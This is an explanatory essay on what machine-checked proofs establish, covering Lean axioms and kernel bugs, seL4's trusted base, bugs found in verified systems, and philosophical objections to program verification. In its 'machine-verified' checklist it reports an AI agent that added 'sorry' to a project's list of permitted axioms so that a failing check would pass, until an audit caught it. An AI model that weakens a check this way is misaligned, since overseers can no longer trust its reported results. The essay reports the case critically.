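Under the repaired rules, the program pays every such bill. The model checker starts at t = 0, finds the states it can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, and checks whether each new state satisfies the property. At the eleventh step it reaches t = 1,100 and stops. It outputs the path to that state, called a counterexample, which here is the eleven payments already found by hand. Because the checker searches shorter paths first, no shorter path in this model breaks the requirement. Smaller bills would not give a shorter one either, since ten payments of at most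 100 dollars total at most 1,000.

The developer then adds the daily limit, which allows an unapproved payment a only if t + a ≤ 1,000. The checker now reaches the totals 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, where the program refuses every further bill and the total no longer changes. None of these eleven reachable states violates the requirement, and the checker has no steps left to explore. For this model, the search is therefore a proof that the requirement holds, however many bills arrive in a day.

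More realistic models have many more states. Bills in whole dollars give 1,001 reachable totals, and bills in whole cents give 100,001. With a separate limit of 1,000 dollars for each of ten payees, the ten totals could combine in 11¹⁰ ways, or about 26 billion, even in steps of 100 dollars. Engineers call this growth state explosion. They reduce it by storing large sets of states as a single formula, or by merging states that differ only in ways that cannot affect the property.

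The result also depends on what the model treats as one step. The model above reads the total, compares it with the limit and pays in one indivisible step. Suppose the owner runs two copies of the program and t is 900. Both copies read 900, both find that another 100 dollars is allowed, and both pay, so 1,100 dollars leaves the account. Each copy then records a total of 1,000. A model checker cannot find this fault in the model above. It will find it if the developer models reading, comparing and paying as separate steps and states the property in terms of the money that has left the account, not the recorded total.

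### Proof by induction

The search covered payments of exactly 100 dollars. A proof by induction covers all amounts at once, provided that one copy of the program handles one bill at a time:

- At the start of the day t = 0, so t ≤ 1,000.
- Suppose t ≤ 1,000 and a bill for a dollars arrives. If the program pays it without approval, the rule guarantees t + a ≤ 1,000, and t + a is the new total. If the program refuses the bill, or a person has approved it, the total does not change.

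The property therefore holds after any number of bills. A property that holds at the start and survives every step is an inductive invariant.

Some true properties are not inductive. If every payment is 100 dollars, the total t is never 950, but the induction step fails for "t is not 950" because that statement allows a total of 850, and one more payment would make it 950. The solution is to prove a stronger property, such as "t is a multiple of 100", which is inductive and implies that t is never 950. Finding a strong enough invariant is often the hardest part of verifying a program, and a person usually has to do it.

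To apply the argument to code, developers write conditions around each piece of it. A **precondition** is what must be true before the code runs, and a **postcondition** is what the code must then make true. The core of the bill-paying program, for unapproved bills, might look like this:

```
if t + a <= 1000:
    t = t + a
    pay(a)
```

The precondition is t ≤ 1,000 and a > 0, and the postcondition is t ≤ 1,000. The induction never used the requirement that a be positive, but without it the program could read a supplier's credit note as a bill for −500 dollars. That would lower t to −500, and the program could then pay out 1,500 dollars on later bills. The proof about t would still be correct, but t would no longer measure the money that had left the account.

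A verification tool works backwards from the postcondition. For the total to be at most 1,000 after the assignment, t + a must be at most 1,000 before it. The tool combines this with what the `if` line guarantees and produces two formulas to prove:

- If t ≤ 1,000 and t + a ≤ 1,000, then t + a ≤ 1,000.
- If t ≤ 1,000 and t + a > 1,000, then t ≤ 1,000.

Both are trivial, but a large program can generate thousands of such formulas, and the tool passes them to a **solver**, which looks for values that would make a formula false. If it establishes that there are none, the formula is proved. If the developer deletes the `if` line, the solver has to check "if t ≤ 1,000 and a > 0, then t + a ≤ 1,000" and might return t = 1,000 and a = 1 as a counterexample. The solver uses only what the precondition states, so its counterexample may describe a situation the program can never reach. In that case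 the developer needs a stronger invariant.

Z3 is a widely used solver. Leonardo de Moura, who later created Lean, wrote it at Microsoft. It powered bug-finding tools there, according to slides from Lean (2026). Anyone who relies on a solver's answer has to trust the solver, so it is part of the **trusted base**, which is everything that must be right for a verified claim to hold but that the proof does not cover. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, another popular solver. The bug, which TBTL found while testing its own verification tool, could have made proofs about cryptographic programs worthless.

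### From specification to code by refinement

The specification has a total t, but the code may not store one. It might instead keep a list of the day's unapproved payments and add them up whenever a bill arrives. To connect the two, the developer states that the sum of the list always equals t, then proves that the empty list matches t = 0 and that whenever the code adds a payment to the list, the specification allows t to rise by the same amount. Every run of the code then corresponds to a run of the specification, so the result t ≤ 1,000 also holds for the sum of the list. This relation is called **refinement**. Large projects often use a chain of refinements, with each version closer to the running program than the last.

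A refinement proof can expose mistakes that the specification cannot express. Suppose the code stores the total in cents as a signed 16-bit number, which has a maximum of 32,767, or 327.67 dollars. On many machines, adding to a number near that maximum can make it wrap round to a large negative value. The stored total would then be far below the payment limit, so the code would keep paying. The developer cannot prove that the code's number equals the specification's t without choosing a wider number type.

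Refinement guarantees only that the code does what the specification permits. If the specification allows but does not require the program to pay a bill when there is room under the limit, code that refuses every bill is a correct refinement.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

Solvers work best on restricted kinds of formula, such as those of Presburger arithmetic. For more general statements, people write proofs in a proof assistant. In Lean, they mostly use tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases" that build a detailed proof for them. Tactics are large, complicated programs and may contain mistakes, so Lean translates every finished proof into a minimal language, and a small program called the **kernel** checks it from the beginning. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this design lets people use a rich set of tools without having to trust them.

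The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe Lean's kernel as around a couple of thousand lines of code. The person, tactic or AI system that finds a proof doesn't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid step.

Kernels have bugs too, and Lean users learned of two in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days after that release, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to a security notice on Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Lean's kernel did so because of a second bug, which the developers fixed on 28 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have this bug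 but had an unrelated one, and that Ramana Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both.

Only code written to exploit the two kernel bugs could trigger them, so they cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith. They matter more when a proof's author, human or machine, is rewarded for getting it accepted. Independent checkers remain the best protection, since a false proof has to pass all of them.

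### Definitions, theorems, axioms and unfinished proofs

A Lean file can contain four kinds of statement that look similar on the page but give very different assurance. Here `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards:

```
def WithinLimit (t : Nat) : Prop := t ≤ 1000

theorem step_ok (t a : Nat) (h : t + a ≤ 1000) :
    WithinLimit (t + a) := h

theorem always_ok (t : Nat) : WithinLimit t := sorry

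axiom total_ok (t : Nat) : t ≤ 1000
```

The first line is a **definition** that introduces "WithinLimit t" as a name for "t ≤ 1000". Lean checks that the definition makes grammatical sense, but a definition is neither true nor false, so there is nothing to prove.

The theorem `step_ok` is the main step of the induction. Its hypothesis, labelled h, is that t + a is at most 1,000. The proof follows the sign `:=` and is just h, because the conclusion restates the hypothesis under the new name.

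The proof of `always_ok` is **unfinished**. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that lets people leave one part of a proof for later while they work on another. This proof can never be finished, because the statement is about every whole number and most whole numbers exceed 1,000. Lean still compiles the file, but prints a warning.

An **axiom** is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The developer who wrote `total_ok` may have meant that the program's total never exceeds 1,000. As written, it claims that every whole number is at most 1,000. It follows that 1,001 ≤ 1,000, which is false, and since a contradiction implies everything, a further line can prove that 2 = 5:

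```
theorem nonsense : 2 = 5 := absurd (total_ok 1001) (by decide)
```

Lean compiles this without any warning. The proof is valid, because 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and no program could do so for every set of axioms. Successful compilation is therefore no evidence that the declared axioms are true, or even consistent.

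Lean tracks which axioms each theorem uses, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. For `nonsense` it lists `total_ok`. For `always_ok` the list contains `sorryAx`, an axiom that Lean uses internally to stand in for the missing proof. For `step_ok` the list is empty. The command also includes axioms that a theorem uses indirectly, through other theorems, which the editor's check marks do not cover. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that a theorem can show two blue check marks while depending on another theorem whose proof is unfinished.

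Most serious proofs in Lean depend on some or all of three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from any collection that has members, one can pick a member.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone forms a new type by treating related objects as the same, related objects do become equal.

The Lean Language Reference describes these three as known to be consistent. Any other name on the list needs an explanation, because it may stand for a calculation that Lean ran as compiled code, outside the kernel, or for an assumption the author added.

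However, the list omits a theorem's hypotheses. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a Lean user proves that 3 = 4 from the hypothesis that 1 = 2, and the command reports no axioms. The theorem is correct but useless, because nobody can prove that 1 = 2. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* has a subtler example, a theorem that a prime number equal to 4 is odd. Logicians call such theorems vacuous. An author can therefore clear the list of doubtful axioms by turning them into hypotheses, but the conclusion will be no better supported.

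### Proving consistency by constructing an instance

Lean can check that a set of axioms is consistent by the method of interpretations. The author packages the axioms as a **type class**, which is a form with blanks to fill in, instead of declaring them. For the theory of "before", the blanks are for a type of objects, a relation between them, and a proof of each of the three axioms. Theorems about "before" then take a completed form as a hypothesis. To show that the form can be completed, the author fills it in with the whole numbers, the relation "less than" and three short proofs. In Lean, the completed form is called an **instance**. If the axioms contradicted one another, nobody could complete the form, unless Lean's own logic were inconsistent.

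A careful reader also checks what fills the blanks. Lean allows a type with no members, and all three axioms hold trivially for such a type because each is a claim about every object and there are none. To rule this out, an author must add an axiom that something exists.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a theory about people. Ludwig von Mises, an economist of the Austrian school, argued almost entirely in prose that economics follows from a few basic truths about purposeful action. The paper restates the foundations as axioms about five kinds of thing: actors, actions, ends, objects and moments in time. Six basic relations connect them, such as an actor performing an action at some moment or ranking one end above another.

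The first instance describes Robinson Crusoe over three moments, with five actions such as foraging and building a net. It satisfies the axioms about the structure of action, which Lean confirms by checking every combination. The full theory adds axioms about preference, scarcity and time. One of them gives every moment a successor, so no finite instance is possible, just as with "before". The second instance therefore uses all the whole numbers as its moments. Crusoe fishes in deep water on even days and from the shore on odd days. Another axiom requires an actor's ranking of ends to agree with his choices, so Crusoe's preferences reverse every day.

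The researchers also prove the law of diminishing marginal utility, which implies that when Crusoe loses one of his five buckets of water, he gives up his least urgent use for them. The formal proof showed that the familiar verbal argument relies on five unstated premises, including that the buckets are interchangeable and that Crusoe serves more urgent ends first. Mises had included all five in the word "rational". Because two sets of axioms can each be consistent and still contradict each other, the researchers give a third instance that satisfies the base theory and the five premises together, which shows that they are jointly consistent.

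All this makes the argument much easier to inspect, and anyone can paste the file into a web page and repeat the check in about thirty seconds. But the instances prove only that the axioms are consistent. Crusoe is fictional, and the Lean file contains no evidence that real people rank their ends in a strict order at every moment. The researchers follow Mises in holding that statistics can illustrate such principles but never refute them.

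Komendarczyk and colleagues leave the reader one task, confirming that the fields of the type class match the axioms in the paper. The command `#print axioms` does not help with this, because the economic axioms enter as hypotheses, which it does not list.

### What the LeJEPA proofs assume

Researchers who build on published mathematics often declare known results as axioms because nobody has yet proved them in Lean. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) is unusually clear about where it does this. LeJEPA is a method for training a neural network to turn observations, such as pictures of a robot arm, into short lists of numbers. The network is not shown the quantities behind the observations, such as the arm's joint angles. The main theorem states that if these hidden quantities follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and change in a particular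 way from one view to the next, the best possible training result recovers them, up to a rotation or reflection.

The Lean files compile without a single `sorry`, but that does not mean Lean has checked everything. The paper's appendix lists 41 components of the proofs and labels 27 "verified" and 14 "axiomatized". One of the 27 is a definition, for which "verified" can mean only that Lean accepts its form.

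The main theorem shows how the work divides. Let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly a hidden quantity in one view correlates with the same quantity in the next. For each number the network produces, the correlation between the two views is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

where the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on add up to 1. The weight w₁ belongs to the part of the output that is linear in the hidden quantities, and the others belong to increasingly curved parts. Since ρ², ρ³ and the rest are all smaller than ρ, the sum is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if w₁ = 1. Training rewards high correlation, so the best network is purely linear.

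Lean has checked the inequality and the condition for equality. The proof takes three things as axioms: the formula for the correlation, the step from w₁ = 1 to "the output is linear", and the step from there to "the output is a rotation or reflection". Lean checks only the algebra connecting these assumptions. The paper also proves that planning in the network's coordinates has the same cost as planning in the true ones. Most of the probability theory in that proof is assumed as axioms, and Lean checks that costs do not change under rotation.

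Klindt and colleagues assume mostly textbook results, some of which Lean's mathematical library already contains in a slightly different form. The most likely problem is an error in copying one of these results, which could make an axiom false. In geometry, for example, *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports that two of the results its Lean proofs took from the literature were wrong. One accurately copied a false published statement, and the other did not match its source.

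### A checklist for "machine-verified"

The phrase "machine-verified" can describe any of the results above. These questions help to find out what a particular claim amounts to.

1. What did the machine check: a model, the source code, the program that actually runs, or a theory? A search through eleven totals gives no assurance about code unless someone has also proved that the code refines the model.

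2. What is the exact statement, and what do its terms mean? This can be a manageable amount of reading. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts the main theorems and all the definitions they need beyond the standard library into 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. Nobody should skip those lines. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes automatically generated files that compiled with no theorem in them, and one in which the definition of a mathematical concept was simply "True".

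3. Which cases did the check cover? A model checker may have tried only payments of 100 dollars, or stopped after a fixed number of steps. An inductive proof covers every case that satisfies its preconditions.

4. Which axioms does the result depend on? "No `sorry`" is only part of the answer. Projects can run the axiom check automatically and compare the output with a list of permitted axioms, but then someone has to guard the list. During the work described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an AI agent added `sorry` to the permitted list so that a failing check would pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later.

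5. Can all the hypotheses be true together? An instance is the best evidence. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a cheaper test, which replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The idea came from a theorem whose wording had passed a review for faithfulness even though its hypotheses were contradictory.

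6. Is the conclusion already among the assumptions? *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) is candid about this. Of twenty results that it grades as narrower than the textbook version, eleven take the textbook conclusion as one of the blanks in the form and then read it off again, so the proof derives nothing.

7. Who ran the check, with which software, and did the author of the proof have a reason to cheat? Lean's manual treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves a statement that a trusted person wrote separately. Check marks in an editor are much weaker evidence. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a nonsensical proof in Lean 4.33.1, the result of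 a flaw outside the kernel.

8. What connects the definitions and axioms to the thing they are supposed to describe? Having no extra axioms does not settle this. Kim (2026), in *Axiom-Free Ontological Trinity*, adds none to Isabelle's logic, works from definitions alone, and concludes that a supreme truth must have exactly three members. Isabelle can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions. A reader who doubts that they describe God, or anything else that exists, has to argue about the definitions.

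## What a machine-checked proof about software leaves open

People have used verified software for long enough to compare the proofs with what went wrong afterwards. The microkernel seL4 has one of the longest records. An operating system's kernel controls the processor and memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. A microkernel contains only the few functions that need this much control, and a mistake in it could defeat the protections of everything running on it.

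### The trusted base of seL4

seL4's developers have connected four descriptions of the kernel with machine-checked proofs. The most abstract consists of three security properties. A program cannot change data without authorization (integrity), block other programs from their resources (availability) or learn their information without authorization (confidentiality). Next comes a specification of the kernel's behavior, then about 10,000 lines of verified code, mostly in the language C, and finally the binary code that the processor executes.

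The proofs show that the specification has the security properties, that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more, and that the binary does what the C code does. They also rule out whole kinds of common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Some processors and configurations have only some of these proofs.

The project publishes a list of what remains in the trusted base, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are these:

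- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor behaves as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel manages these parts of the processor correctly, and they have no other effect on its behavior.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into its starting state correctly.
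- **Devices.** No device that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, overwrites the kernel.
- **Information channels.** The hardware model includes every route by which information could leak from one program to another.

The developers know that the assumption about information channels is false. A program can sometimes infer what another program is doing by timing its own operations, for instance because they slow down when the other program has pushed its data out of a shared cache. The confidentiality proof covers leaks through storage inside the kernel but not through timing. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work on proving that the kernel prevents timing leaks too. That proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so it would replace the false assumption with an assumption that the hardware meets the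 contract.

The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble. *seL4*, an early paper on the project, assumed that the compiler was correct as well. On supported processors, automatic tools now compare the compiler's output with the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. The proof still relies on assumptions about assembly code, hardware and boot code, as it did then.

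The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the developers completed the correctness proof in 2009. It also reports that, over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in configurations without proofs, such as the multicore one. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, and some of these tests check whether the specification describes what they intended.

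### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes built by other people. In these systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay in agreement when machines crash or messages get lost. The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages, cut disk writes short and produced spurious errors. They found 16 bugs.

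| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specifications and stated properties | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a message that the prover had crashed, and reported false claims as verified |
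| The verified protocols for keeping servers in agreement | 0 | |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could crash or hang a server. In one of these, code generated from a verified function ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs. To see whether such bugs were common elsewhere, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They caution against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the proofs seem to have prevented the mistakes they covered.

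Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had already found a similar pattern. They wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. When one result differed from the others, they suspected the compiler that had produced it. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

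Researchers testing several compilers found bugs in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the meaning of the source program. In the first serious bug, the compiled program treated −1 as larger than a value that is always 0 or 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the part of CompCert that first processes the source code, and the proof did not cover that part. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a 16-bit number. Another tool caught the oversized numbers before they could do harm.

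Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage, where the compiler rewrites a program to make it faster. Other compilers had many bugs in this stage. CompCert's main developer extended the proofs, partly in response to their reports, and by early 2011 they had tested the version then in development for about six years of processor time without finding any wrong output. The tests did not cover recursion, strings or floating-point numbers, because Csmith, which generated the test programs, did not produce programs with these features.

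### Two cases from 2026

Cryptographic code is well suited to verification because standards define precisely what it should compute. Cryspen develops a cryptographic library called libcrux. Its documentation, which includes Cryspen's *Security Policy*, calls it "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) drew attention to a bug in how libcrux computed digests, short fingerprints of data that many cryptographic methods rely on. On processors without special instructions for computing digests, substitute code passed the wrong arguments and produced wrong digests. As a result, two machines could fail to agree on a key or reject each other's signatures.

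The substitute code had no proof. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that he had introduced the bug himself and that the modern machines he used to test the library never ran that code. He wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified parts and invited people to look. Symbolic Software answered that it had found three bugs. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and one was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete.

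*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the total number of vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library to thirteen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs. One of these was an incorrect specification of a multiplication, which other proofs had taken as an axiom. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, and the paper is a preprint, so the dispute may not be over. But Bhargavan also reports that in nine years of use, the developers of HACL*, an older verified library that runs in Firefox and Linux, twice had to correct a specification and then change the code and proofs to match.

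Cryspen's tools also translate the program from the language Rust into F*, a language for writing proofs, and the proofs are about the translation. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that the translation does not always preserve the program's meaning. If so, a proof about the F* version could be correct while the Rust program behaves differently.

Another program, lean-zip, did better. Ten AI agents wrote this file compressor in Lean, together with proofs about it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how another AI agent attacked it, working on a copy without the theorems so that it would not know the code was verified. The agent set up fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code.

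They did find a crash and a more serious flaw. A 156-byte file could crash the program if its header listed several exabytes of data, because the code that reads headers had no proofs and did not check the size. The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far past the end of the reserved space.

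The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the clean result is weaker evidence that the program always restores a file correctly.

### True proofs that mislead

A valid proof can be less useful than it appears. The property may hold **vacuously**, meaning that no case could violate it. For example, the theorem that a prime number equal to 4 is odd holds because no such number exists. Suppose the developer of the bill-paying program asks a model checker to confirm that the program never pays more than 100 dollars on a bill without approval. In the simplest model described earlier, every bill is for exactly 100 dollars, so the checker would confirm the property even for a program that pays every bill it receives.

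One of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found was of this type. A test program for Chapar uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The developers meant to check that the photo was there, but instead they checked that the post was not empty. That check could never fail, because it ran only if the post read "Uploaded".

The usual remedy is to have the tool search for an example in which the situation does arise. In the bill-paying model, the tool would find no bill above 100 dollars, and the developer would notice the omission. Another remedy is negative testing, in which developers break the program on purpose and check whether the verification fails.

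A theorem can also lack **faithfulness**, meaning that it does not express what its author intended. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing and then decompressing data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem is useful, but "compression works" also means, among other things, that the output follows the standard format and is usually smaller than the input.

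IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that carried out "withdraw 100 dollars" twice would take too much money. IronFleet's code did guard against duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code saying so.

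Someone other than a specification's author can look for flaws in it by deriving its consequences and checking whether they are acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that, under the combined specification, a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value. Developers can also try to verify a larger program that relies on the specification, since the proof will fail if it needs a guarantee the specification lacks. But the larger program needs its own specification, which people still have to judge.

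A **false domain assumption** can also undermine a true proof, as with the aircraft on the wet runway. Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If an old message arrived twice, a server could overwrite a newer value with an older one. A user might then see the reply to a question but not the question. Developers can look for false assumptions by creating bad conditions in tests, as Fonseca and colleagues did. They can also change the program so it no longer needs the assumption, for example by having servers acknowledge each message and ignore duplicates.

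### The objections of Fetzer and Smith

Fonseca and colleagues treat these faults as reducible through better tools and more testing. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that part of the problem is permanent. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process that depends on circuits and electricity as well as logic. People learn how physical things behave through observation, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable and generally applicable way to guarantee how programs perform. He considered the phrase "program verification" misleading because it used "program" for both the algorithm and the physical process.

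Trail of Bits found a string-handling flaw in Lean that made a function's compiled code behave differently from its logical definition. When a caller requested one byte at an extremely distant position in a string, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. The running program could therefore violate a property that had been correctly proved about the definition.

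Brian Cantwell Smith had raised a different objection in 1985, which would apply even if computers never malfunctioned. Every program works with a model of the world that leaves most things out, and its specification uses the terms of that model. A proof can show that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the model fits the world. Smith's example was a system that warns of a missile attack. Engineers might prove that the computer raises the voltage on a certain wire when it receives certain signals, but people want the country to launch its missiles only if an attack is real. In one incident, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to go into service. A computer can process such a tape exactly as specified and still produce a false alarm.

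In Jackson and Zave's notation, a proof of K, S ⊢ R does not show that the domain assumptions K are true, which is the subject of Smith's objection, or that the physical machine satisfies the specification S, which is the subject of Fetzer's.

### How practitioners reply

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a quick refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If a specification is true of everything, a single logical step proves that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware, so program verification is possible. The argument works against the claim as Ladkin states it, but not against Fetzer's narrower claim that proofs cannot completely guarantee performance. Such a proof also gives no assurance, because the specification excludes nothing.

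Other practitioners accept that claim but deny that it matters much. The seL4 developers agree that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. A cosmic ray, for example, could change the computer's memory and make their predictions wrong. But tests offer no protection against cosmic rays either. They argue that a proof lets a reviewer concentrate on a short list of specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that people have to address every assumption somehow, though not necessarily with another proof. For instance, someone who verifies the design of a secure system usually assumes that nobody can break the encryption, and leaves that question to cryptographers.

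*Formal Verification, Casually Explained* reduces the assumptions to three: the specification matches the idea behind it, the verifier catches any error in the proof, and the model captures every real event that affects the program. It gives a longer list for ordinary software, which includes the assumption that all the programmers understand the specification in the same way. Each of the three is broad, however. Most of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found would count as failures of the third assumption.

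The evidence supports the practitioners on two points. First, the results for CompCert's middle stage and the three distributed systems suggest that proofs remove whole classes of error. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component can violate a verified property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or tools contain another that hides it. Second, many assumptions can be tested. The bugs in the distributed systems were mostly in components of a few hundred lines, and the testing tools that Fonseca and colleagues built detected 13 of the 16 automatically.

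It is less clear that the lists of assumptions are complete. The seL4 developers acknowledge this problem for memory. They assume that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and justify this by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. They chose those conditions themselves, and the machine-checked proof would not reveal a missing one. The developers of the distributed systems overlooked several assumptions until someone else looked for them. People can test an assumption only after they have thought of it, so Smith's objection is harder to answer than Fetzer's.

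### Software without a specification

Everything so far assumes there is a specification to verify against. Mike Dodds, who works on formal verification for Galois' clients, argues in the company's *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most software has none. He imagines hostile aliens demanding a fully verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. Humanity could probably deliver it at enormous expense, because people already know what a compiler should do and have verified one. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody would know what to prove. Dodds thinks a precise and coherent specification may be impossible to write for many systems.

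Dodds says that useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe behavior at a clear boundary, have the agreement of the system's designers and users, and change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels allow specifications like this, and they are also the best-known successes of verification. Most other systems instead have documents, tests and habits that partly conflict. When Dodds tells clients that their system does something their documents rule out, they often reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed it six months ago.

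Dodds's main example is PDF, which is hard to specify even though it has a carefully maintained standard and many working programs that read it. Users tend to blame the program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. He reports that in a large collection of PDFs, most files are neither clearly compliant with the standard nor clearly malicious. Galois worked on a formal specification for several years, but it doesn't match what existing programs do or settle what they should do.

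Dodds bases his claim on experience with clients, not on a survey, and his title overstates it. He accepts that most systems have a core that follows some formal specification, and that partial specifications are useful. For instance, the Rust compiler checks that ordinary Rust programs are free of memory errors without a specification of what the programs should do, so a browser written in Rust could have that guarantee even if nobody can specify what a browser is.

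Dodds expects the lack of specifications to matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. The ten agents that built lean-zip are an early sign of this change, but their task had an established format and an obvious property to prove. He predicts that if proofs become abundant, people will quickly verify the compilers and microkernels and then get stuck, because an AI system cannot tell them what they want. Neural networks raise the same difficulty, since their developers usually have examples of the behavior they want instead of a definition.

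## Using formal specifications to assure AI systems

The developers of a neural network have its exact code and can compute its output for any input. The network multiplies its input by fixed numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as "replace anything negative with zero", and repeats this through many layers. But the developers have no specification of the outputs they want. If the developers of a pedestrian detector could state precisely which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, they could program that definition directly. Instead, they collect examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network does well on them.

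Proving that a neural network behaves correctly requires a statement of what it should do. Some researchers choose a narrow property of the network's outputs. Others model the environment in which an AI system acts and specify what must not happen there. AI systems also write ordinary programs, which can have conventional specifications. Developers also publish plain-English documents about how their language models should behave.

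### Proofs about a network

The most common property is **local robustness**, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Suppose a network f gives every class i a score fᵢ(x) and picks the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be a picture whose correct class is c. The network is robust around x₀ with radius ε if

for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value, and every other class j: f_c(x) > f_j(x).

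If ε is 2/255, each pixel value can change by up to two of its 255 steps, which people can hardly see. The property requires only that pictures almost identical to a known picture of a cat get the same label, so nobody has to define what a cat is.

Testing cannot settle this because there are too many possible inputs. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take five levels, there are 5³⁰⁷² pictures to try, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Verifiers therefore calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once.

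For example, suppose the owner of the bill-paying program adds a very small network that flags unusual bills. Its input x is the bill minus the payee's usual amount, in hundreds of dollars. Two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the network flags the bill if the score y = a + b exceeds 1.5. The owner wants a proof that the network never flags a bill within 100 dollars of the usual amount, which means whenever x is between −1 and 1.

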